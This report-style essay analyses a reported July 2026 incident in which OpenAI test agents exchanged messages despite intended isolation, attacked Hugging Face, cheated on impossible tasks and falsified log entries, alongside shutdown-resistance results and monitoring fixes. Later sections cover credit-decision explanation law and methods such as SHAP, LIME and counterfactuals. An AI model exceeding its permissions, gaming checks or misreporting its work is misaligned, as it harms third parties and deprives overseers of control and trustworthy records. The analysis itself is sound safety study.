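In July 2026 OpenAI tested the abilities of tens of thousands of agents with a set of hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI scored the exercises. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat.

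OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when agents in earlier runs generated so much traffic that an internal system failed. The company investigated, paused several evaluations and replaced the system, which also erased the messages the agents had left there. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

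Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored a verifiable stop order in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. These results are compatible because the shutdown tests didn't measure what an agent does before anyone tells it to stop. OpenAI had also switched off some of the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for the exercises.

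Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only later. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the report gives much stronger evidence about what the agents under investigation did than about why nobody stopped them sooner.

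### Commands, feedback and a wrong picture of the system

Safety engineers use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to locate such failures. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In STAMP, a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and keeps a picture of its condition. People can lose control through a fault in any of these, or through delays between them, even if every component works as designed.

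In the Palisade test, the fault lay mostly in two conflicting commands. Commands can also get lost. Li and colleagues describe agents whose software shortens a long record of work to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". In the July incident, the instructions stated clearly which methods were allowed, and the agents discussed this rule at length, but many had an order they could not carry out as given. Telling them to report impossible tasks, and giving them an easy way to do so, might have removed much of the reason to cheat.

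Feedback was probably the larger problem. The agents described the attack openly in their written reasoning, but a log helps a controller only if a person or program reads it in time to act. The main message board was in use for more than three days before the coordinators stopped. Some agents also altered their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. The agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer and rarely mentioned hiding from people, but false entries also mislead people who read the log.

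OpenAI also misunderstood the system. It set up the exercises believing that the agents were isolated, and restarted them after a repair that did not keep the agents apart. To correct that misunderstanding, its engineers needed to know what the agents could reach and whom they could contact, but not how the models computed each step.

Barrett and colleagues developed their scheme for a simple system with one controller and left systems of many agents to later work, so applying it to 1,200 cooperating agents goes beyond its intended scope. They also draw on a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight. The July incident had elements of both. If a programmer switched to automatic approval and stopped watching, the loss would be purely passive.

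### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since changed how it stops its agents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools introduced in August that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September the company again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

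OpenAI set out its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a halt order ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

The time that matters runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to its end:

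$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} .$$

The August rules allow up to an hour between detection and the decision to pause. If the full hour is used, the 35 seconds make up about 1 per cent of the delay. An automatic stop needs no human decision, but it causes more false alarms and still depends on detection. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. An alert that first evening would have left more than two days to prevent the attack, even if the decision had taken an hour.

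A fast halt also can't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, so SecurityWeek gives equal weight to OpenAI's stronger barriers, which should keep a breach in one job from giving access to the internet or the company's internal networks. Monitoring also adds to computing costs, which gives a company under pressure a reason to do less of it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20 per cent.

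### Whether autonomy was the cause

None of this evidence isolates the effect of autonomy. In Anthropic's study, experienced users gave their agents more freedom, but they may also have chosen different tasks, written better instructions and worked with a better product. The figures measure how people behaved and provide little evidence of how much harm resulted.

The shutdown tests come closer to a controlled experiment because they keep the model and its task the same. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of cases without a signature and in none with one. The runs also differed in the instructions about how to respond and in the number of positions tested, so the signature may not account for the whole difference. Still, the operator's control changed greatly while the agent's autonomy stayed the same. Capability doesn't explain the pattern either, because Palisade's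 most capable models resisted most, while in the newer tests with signatures, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 complied more reliably than the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B.

Several factors coincided in the July incident, so their effects are hard to separate. The agents were highly capable, ran for days without supervision, had more access than OpenAI intended and worked on tasks that were often impossible. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they helped one another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR still wants to know, among other things, what particular training runs contributed.

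Poor engineering clearly played a part. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI's own remedies were largely better barriers and monitoring. But eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models that reached real organisations during evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to one company. Autonomy also mattered, because such an attack could hardly have grown if a person had checked every action. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, no company could have supplied enough people to check them all.

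To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks, permissions and monitoring, and change only how often a person has to approve its actions. They would count how often it exceeded its instructions and how quickly someone corrected it. Some tasks would have to be impossible to complete by permitted means, since an agent that can succeed that way has less reason to try others.

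## What the law requires when it asks for an explanation

OpenAI responded to the break-in at Hugging Face mostly with barriers and monitoring, which work even if no one can explain how a model computes its output. Legislators who wrote rules on explanation usually had a different problem in mind, that of an organisation which makes a decision about someone and cannot or will not give its reasons. These rules therefore suit the case of a refused loan applicant much better than that of a software agent.

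### One word for several duties

The European Union has the most rules on explanation. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over information about them. A new Consumer Credit Directive adds duties for lenders. The AI Act adds duties for the provider, who develops or markets a high-risk system, and for the deployer, who uses it at work. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has made lenders give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. American and Canadian bank supervisors also publish guidance on what people inside a bank must understand about its models.

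| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | When | Model or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person concerned | The logic involved in an automated decision | On request, normally within a month | Mainly the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | The credit assessment and the part automated processing played in it | On request, under national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Decision |
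| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; the start date is unclear | Decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | What the system can do, its limits and how to interpret its output | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Model |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer to the people who supervise the system | Enough to monitor, interpret and overrule it | During use, from the same dates | Both |
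| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider to the authorities | Design, data, tests and general logic | Before sale, from the same dates | Model |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Within 30 days, or on request | Decision |
| US model-risk guidance | Developers to the bank's validators, managers and examiners | Why the model's design is sound and how well it works | Before and during use, since 2011 | Model |
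| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Model owners to managers and the supervisor | The model's purpose, design, limits and performance | Before and during use, from 1 May 2027 | Model |

In the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The term is unrelated to control theory.

Only the GDPR, the directive, Article 86 and the American statute entitle the refused applicant to any information. None of the rules in the table bans a model outright for being hard to interpret.

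The software agent falls outside nearly all of these requirements. Rewriting a payment component is not a decision about a person, and it is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But if the payment system belongs to a European bank, a separate law on digital resilience requires the bank to record, test, approve and verify changes to its systems. A bank that followed this law would probably have noticed the disabled security check without asking anyone to explain the model.

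### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

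Lenders often buy their credit scores, and it was unclear whether the seller of a score makes a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in a German case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which facts it used or how much each one counted, and it added that its customers made the actual decisions.

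If the CJEU had accepted that last argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation. SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender that made the decision did not have the information. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when it plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit.

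The ruling closes that gap, but whether it applies depends on how the lender uses the score. It clearly applies to a bank that always refuses applicants below a limit. It is less clear whether it applies when a loan officer overrules the score one time in five, because the ruling sets no percentage. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement, so an officer who approves every suggested refusal would not change the legal position.

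### A phone contract for ten euros a month

For decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

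The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the check to her. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, and in October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

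That judgment was final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had provided no further information. CK sued the city, and the court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to hand over. The expert's minimum list included:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
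- the formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had described its rule correctly.

The CJEU held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of the computation does not excuse the controller from this duty. For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

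The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be, in this report's terms, faithful as well as readable. Dun & Bradstreet's account was easy to understand but apparently didn't describe the computation that led to the refusal. The CJEU said the agency would have to explain the difference if the national court confirmed that there was one. The judgment leaves open the technical question of whether the available methods can provide a faithful and readable explanation for a neural network.

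The judgment is less useful to someone who wants to check the explanation. The expert's list would have let CK recompute her score. A sentence about what would have changed the result is much easier to understand, but she would have to take it on trust. She can check the input data, because the right of access separately entitles her to a copy. The CJEU did not give her a general right to the formula or to other people's scores. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the required explanation slightly more broadly than the judgment, as covering both which data the controller used and how it used them.

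Few people would pursue a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract for as long as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and because the court only interprets the law, her case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could keep its scoring logic secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Austrian law went further and normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret.

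The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If a controller thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the applicant may see. It may withhold some of the material, but the applicant should still learn something.

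Suppose the bank's model uses 20 facts about each applicant. The authority could read all the weights in confidence, then order the bank to tell the applicant that missed payments counted most and how much difference fewer would have made. A competitor could not rebuild the model from that one answer, but it might learn a good deal from thousands of them. The bank therefore has a better argument for withholding exact figures than for withholding the reasons.

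*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) welcomes the ruling but calls it a first step, because consumers still can't obtain protected information directly. That is true of the model's weights, but the procedure protects only the secret parts, and the controller must still give the person an explanation they can understand. The procedure also creates a lot of work for the authorities, who need someone who knows enough about scoring models to judge whether a bank's claim of secrecy is justified.

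The EU may yet change the GDPR. *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* notes that the Commission's reform package of November 2025 proposed amendments to both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act changes became law in July 2026 in a separate regulation that left the GDPR unchanged. The GDPR proposal would rewrite Article 22 to clarify that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It would also let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. The first change would make automated refusals easier to justify, and the second could give companies a new ground for resisting requests from people who want evidence for a lawsuit.

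### Credit rules that also cover human decisions

Article 22 protects the applicant only if the decision is automated. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so it also protects the applicant when a loan officer reads the score and then decides.

The consumer can ask for a person at the lender to give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and how it affected the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The lender has to tell consumers about these rights, but it doesn't have to change its decision.

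A directive takes effect through national law, so an applicant relies on the national statute, whose wording may differ between countries. Member states had to apply their versions from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. For mortgages, an older directive requires lenders to tell refused applicants if the decision was based on automated processing, which is much less than an explanation.

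### What the AI Act adds

Much of the explanation that the AI Act requires goes to the deployer rather than the affected person. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required input data. It must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore sell the bank a neural network with no such features, as long as the bank can still interpret and use the scores. How interpretable the scores must be will depend on technical standards and, eventually, court rulings.

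Article 14 deals with the people who supervise the system. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. The Act mostly assumes that explanations help them do this, but whether they do is an empirical question.

Under Annex IV, the technical file that a provider prepares for the authorities describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, the training data and the test results. This could amount to a nearly complete explanation of a logistic regression, but the provider of a large network could fill in every heading and still not know why the model scored one applicant as it did. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality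 authorities, can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. This benefits applicants indirectly, because such a body can find a pattern of discrimination that no single refusal would reveal.

Article 86 is the exception because it gives a right to the affected person. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, points out that the deployer has this duty even when a person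 takes part in the decision.

The guide overstates the case when it describes this right as cumulative with the GDPR, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. A refused borrower can usually rely on the GDPR or the new credit rules. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used an AI ranking but exercised their own judgment, because neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor consumer credit law covers that decision.

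### Whether Article 86 can already be used

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections cover how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and most duties of providers and deployers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products.

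The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation neither changes nor mentions it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general application date still covers every provision without its own date. Taken alone, this means people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026.

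The amended Article 111(2), however, covers high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply. The Act applies to their operators "only if, as from that date, those systems are subject to significant changes". Operators include deployers, and Article 86 is part of the Act. On a literal reading, the bank could tell the applicant that Article 86 does not apply because its scoring model went into service in 2024, before the relevant date of 2 December 2027, and has not undergone significant changes from that date. Deployers could make the same argument about every scoring model in use today, so the right would exist but nobody could yet enforce it.

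The applicant can point out that the preamble to the amending regulation presents the grace period as extra time for providers, and discusses product designs and certification, not explanations to individuals. A deployer can describe a model's role in a decision without redesigning the model. It would also be odd for legislators to keep August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 if it could not apply to any system for another sixteen months.

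But the legislators may just have overlooked it. The original version of Article 111(2) set its cut-off at 2 August 2026, when Article 86 started to apply, so the right would have covered new systems at once. When legislators moved the cut-off, they extended the exemption but left Article 86's date unchanged. The postponement also leaves deployers without much of what they would need, because Article 13's instructions come later. The duty to tell people that a listed high-risk system is being used on them comes later too, and someone who does not know that an AI system took part has little reason to ask about it.

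The literal reading is probably the safer prediction because the text refers to the whole Act and to all operators. No CJEU ruling settles the point, and neither timeline addresses it. The deployer guide gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but its advice predates the amendment. Someone affected now can still send a request, and should also rely on the GDPR or credit law where they apply.

The exemption could last beyond 2027. According to the preamble to the European Union's law, if a provider lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys an unchanged scoring model in 2029 might therefore not have to comply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

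The amending regulation also gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems. A company that fails to comply risks a fine. In this use of the word, an "explanation" goes to a body with inspectors, outside experts and access to the system.

### American reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan, whether they decided using a neural network, a points table or a loan officer's judgment. A lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must either include the reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

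Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, no fixed number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at their address too briefly or explaining why length of residence predicts default.

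The interpretation gives two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose the applicant got 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. People who just passed averaged 25 and 22, and all applicants averaged 45 and 30. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant was 5 points short on income and 12 short on payment history. Compared with all applicants, the applicant was 25 points short on income and 20 short on payment history. A letter based on either method would be lawful, but the two letters might lead the applicant to work on different things first.

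Complex models make it harder to identify the principal reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons. The legal news site JD Supra noted that this included lenders who use someone else's model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

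The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars interpreted an existing legal duty, so lenders still have to give specific principal reasons. An applicant can still argue in court that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give them. But the federal regulator is no longer publicly committed to that view, so lenders are under less pressure to choose models they can explain.

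A larger change came in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, effective from 21 July, that removes the regulation's "effects test". Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and adds restrictions on special credit programmes. GAO, the congressional audit office, lists the same three areas in its summary, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and none of them concerns notices of refusal.

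The applicant's letter therefore looks the same as before, but it may be less useful. If it names a factor that happens to exclude many people of one ethnic group, that effect alone no longer violates Regulation B. An explanation is most useful when the reader can act on it, and here that depends as much on the legislator's and regulator's other choices as on the wording of the notice.

### Explanations inside the bank

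In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on banks' use of models. They expected a bank to examine whether a model's theory and design are sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, did not build it and have enough authority to get it changed.

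This requires a good deal of explanation, but only to specialists and managers. Even in 2011 the supervisors accepted that a bank might use a bought-in model it could not fully inspect because the supplier kept the details secret, provided that the bank relied more on varying the inputs to see how the output changed and on comparisons with other models. In October 2025 the OCC began to loosen this approach by telling smaller banks that they need not validate every model annually.

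Canada's federal financial supervisor has written a newer rule, Guideline E-23, that expressly covers AI. It will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Each institution must keep an inventory of its models, rate them by risk and apply stricter checks to the riskier ones. For AI models, the institution must consider explainability, among other things. The guideline covers both a life insurer that prices policies with a neural network and a bank that scores loans, whereas the American notice rules cover only credit.

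E-23 does not give Canadian borrowers a right to an explanation when they are refused a loan. Quebec's privacy law is closer to the European model. It lets people ask the organisations it covers for the reasons and main factors behind a fully automated decision, and present their case to a member of staff.

### What the refused applicant can demand

Suppose the applicant lives in the EU, wanted to borrow €15,000 and received the refusal in December 2026. The bank uses the logistic regression in which each missed payment doubles the odds of default. It refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 10 per cent, and this applicant, with three missed payments, had an estimated risk of 20 per cent.

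If the software decides alone, the applicant can use Article 15(1)(h) to ask how the bank arrived at the result. A formula is not enough. The bank could write that it used income, existing debts and payment history, that missed payments weighed most heavily, and that it would have approved the loan with one missed payment instead of three. One missed payment would have put the estimated risk at about 6 per cent, while two would have put it at about 11 per cent, just over the limit. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the data and have errors corrected, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody with the same name.

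If the bank bought the score from an agency and nearly always follows it, the applicant can put the same questions to the agency. A claim of trade secrecy doesn't end the request, but the applicant may wait a long time while an authority reviews the file. If a loan officer genuinely made the decision, using the score as one piece of evidence, the GDPR right may not apply. The national version of Article 18(8) still does, and the applicant can ask for a review as well as an explanation.

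An American applicant with the same record would normally get reasons, or at least notice of the right to them, without asking. The letter might just say "delinquent credit obligations" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". It would arrive sooner than most answers under the GDPR but give less detail, because the lender need not say how many missed payments were too many. The bank does not have to justify the 10 per cent limit to the applicant in either place.

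## Explaining a scoring model: feature weights and counterfactuals

The CJEU expects the bank to describe what its model did with the applicant's data, in words the applicant can follow. If the model is a logistic regression, the bank can get most of that description from the weights. A neural network, or hundreds of decision trees added together, requires a separate "post-hoc" method that works out an explanation after the model has produced its score.

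The best-known methods for explaining a scoring model are Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Shapley values and LIME are forms of feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input variables. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. For all three, a program runs the model on altered records and compares the scores, so nobody has to look inside the model.

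### Four scores and a cutoff

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 620. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only income and debt, each with two possible values.

| | Ordinary debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 700 | 680 |
| Low income | 660 | 580 |

The refused applicant has a low income and high debt, and scores 580. Low income alone lowers the score by 40 points and high debt alone lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 120. If the model had only added the two penalties, the applicant would have scored 640 and got the loan. The extra 60 points deducted for the combination led to the refusal.

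### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a sum together should divide it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his method to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the applicant's features as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant.

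With the ordinary applicant as the reference, the gap is 580 − 700 = −120. To divide this gap between income and debt, we start from the ordinary record and change one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value. If income changes first, the score falls by 40, then by another 80 when debt changes. If debt changes first, the score falls by 20, then by another 100 when income changes. A feature's Shapley value is the average score change from that feature over all possible orders, which is −70 for income and −50 for debt.

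For $n$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's. The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ joins $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half.

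Shapley values always add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. A feature that never affects the score gets zero, two features with identical effects get equal values, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values. Shapley proved that no other formula has all of these properties. In a logistic regression, the order in which features are changed doesn't affect how much each one adds to the log-odds, so a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant and the reference on that feature.

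A model with 20 features has $2^{20}$ combinations of features, over a million for each reference. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, although a fast exact method exists for decision trees.

The formula splits the 60 points for the combination equally, so income's −70 consists of its own −40 plus −30, and debt's −50 consists of its own −20 plus −30. An applicant who receives only the totals can't tell that neither problem would have led to a refusal on its own. The formula also leaves out the cutoff. If the bank raised it to 670, reducing the debt alone would no longer be enough, with a score of 660, but a higher income alone still would be, with a score of 680. The Shapley values would stay at −70 and −50 because they explain the score, not the decision.

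### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), replaces the model with a simple formula that is roughly right near one applicant. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original, then looks for the simple formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

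where $f(z)$ is the model's score for copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of that copy and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

The small example has only four possible records. Suppose every difference from the applicant halves a record's weight. Without a complexity penalty, the best linear formula then takes off 80 points for low income and 60 for high debt, and predicts a score of 587 for the applicant instead of the actual 580. With equal weights, it takes off 70 and 50, which matches the Shapley values. The bank's model doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall, so whoever runs LIME has to choose. With more features, the program draws the copies at random, so two runs for the same applicant can give different answers.

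### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The program searches for the record $x'$ that is closest to the applicant's record $x$ and would have passed:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')\ge 620 .$$

The applicant has two such records, because an ordinary income would have given them 680 points and an ordinary debt would have given them 660. The bank could truthfully write either "We would have approved the loan if your income had been ordinary" or "We would have approved the loan if your debt had been ordinary." Which change is smaller depends on the distance $d$, and to define it someone has to decide how many euros of monthly income equal a thousand euros of debt. Some programs avoid the choice by returning several different counterfactuals.

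A counterfactual is easier to check than a feature weight, since anyone with access to the model can enter the altered record and look at the score. But the applicant can't always act on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who would have got the loan at the age of 50 or younger, which could be evidence of age discrimination. A change the applicant can make to get a different decision next time, such as cancelling a credit card, is called recourse. It may not work if the bank has retrained its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

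### The same applicant with a different main reason

The ordinary applicant is only one possible reference. The bank could also compare the refused applicant with someone with a low income but ordinary debt who passed with 660 points. Both incomes are low, so income gets a Shapley value of 0, and debt gets the whole gap of −80 points.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
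| Ordinary income, ordinary debt | 700 | −70 | −50 |
| Low income, ordinary debt | 660 | 0 | −80 |
| Ordinary income, high debt | 680 | −100 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 680 | −57 | −43 |

The applicant and the model are the same in every row of the table, and every number is correct, but the main reason for the refusal is income in one row and debt in another. Averaging over several references still requires choosing them, because the result depends on which applicants are included. If the bank left out the third applicant, the averages would be −35 for income and −65 for debt.

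Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in a more realistic simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the lower score. They then compared the applicant with people who had passed but had more similar payment histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest factor.

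Even for a simple points table, American rules let lenders choose the comparison group used to explain a score. Complex models are even harder to explain because a feature's effect depends on the other features.

Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a feature's contribution to the score from what it shows about the risk of default. Suppose the rest of an applicant's record implies a 10 per cent risk of default, and including their revolving credit use raises it to 20 per cent. This multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. But if the payment history already shows the same financial trouble, revolving credit use may add almost nothing to the estimated risk, even when the model deducts many points for it. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank's worry is reasonable is asking about the risk, which a Shapley value of the score doesn't measure.

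### Disagreement between methods, models and years

Krishna, Han and co-authors (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and most had seen explanation methods contradict one another in their own work. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a sampled form of Shapley values, to models for four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, what order they ranked in and whether each one raised or lowered the output. When asked how they would settle such conflicts, data scientists mostly gave rules of thumb.

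Explanations can be compared by their faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what the model actually computed. However, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the features that an explanation names and measures how much of the result remains. The comprehensiveness test removes those features and measures how much of the result is lost.

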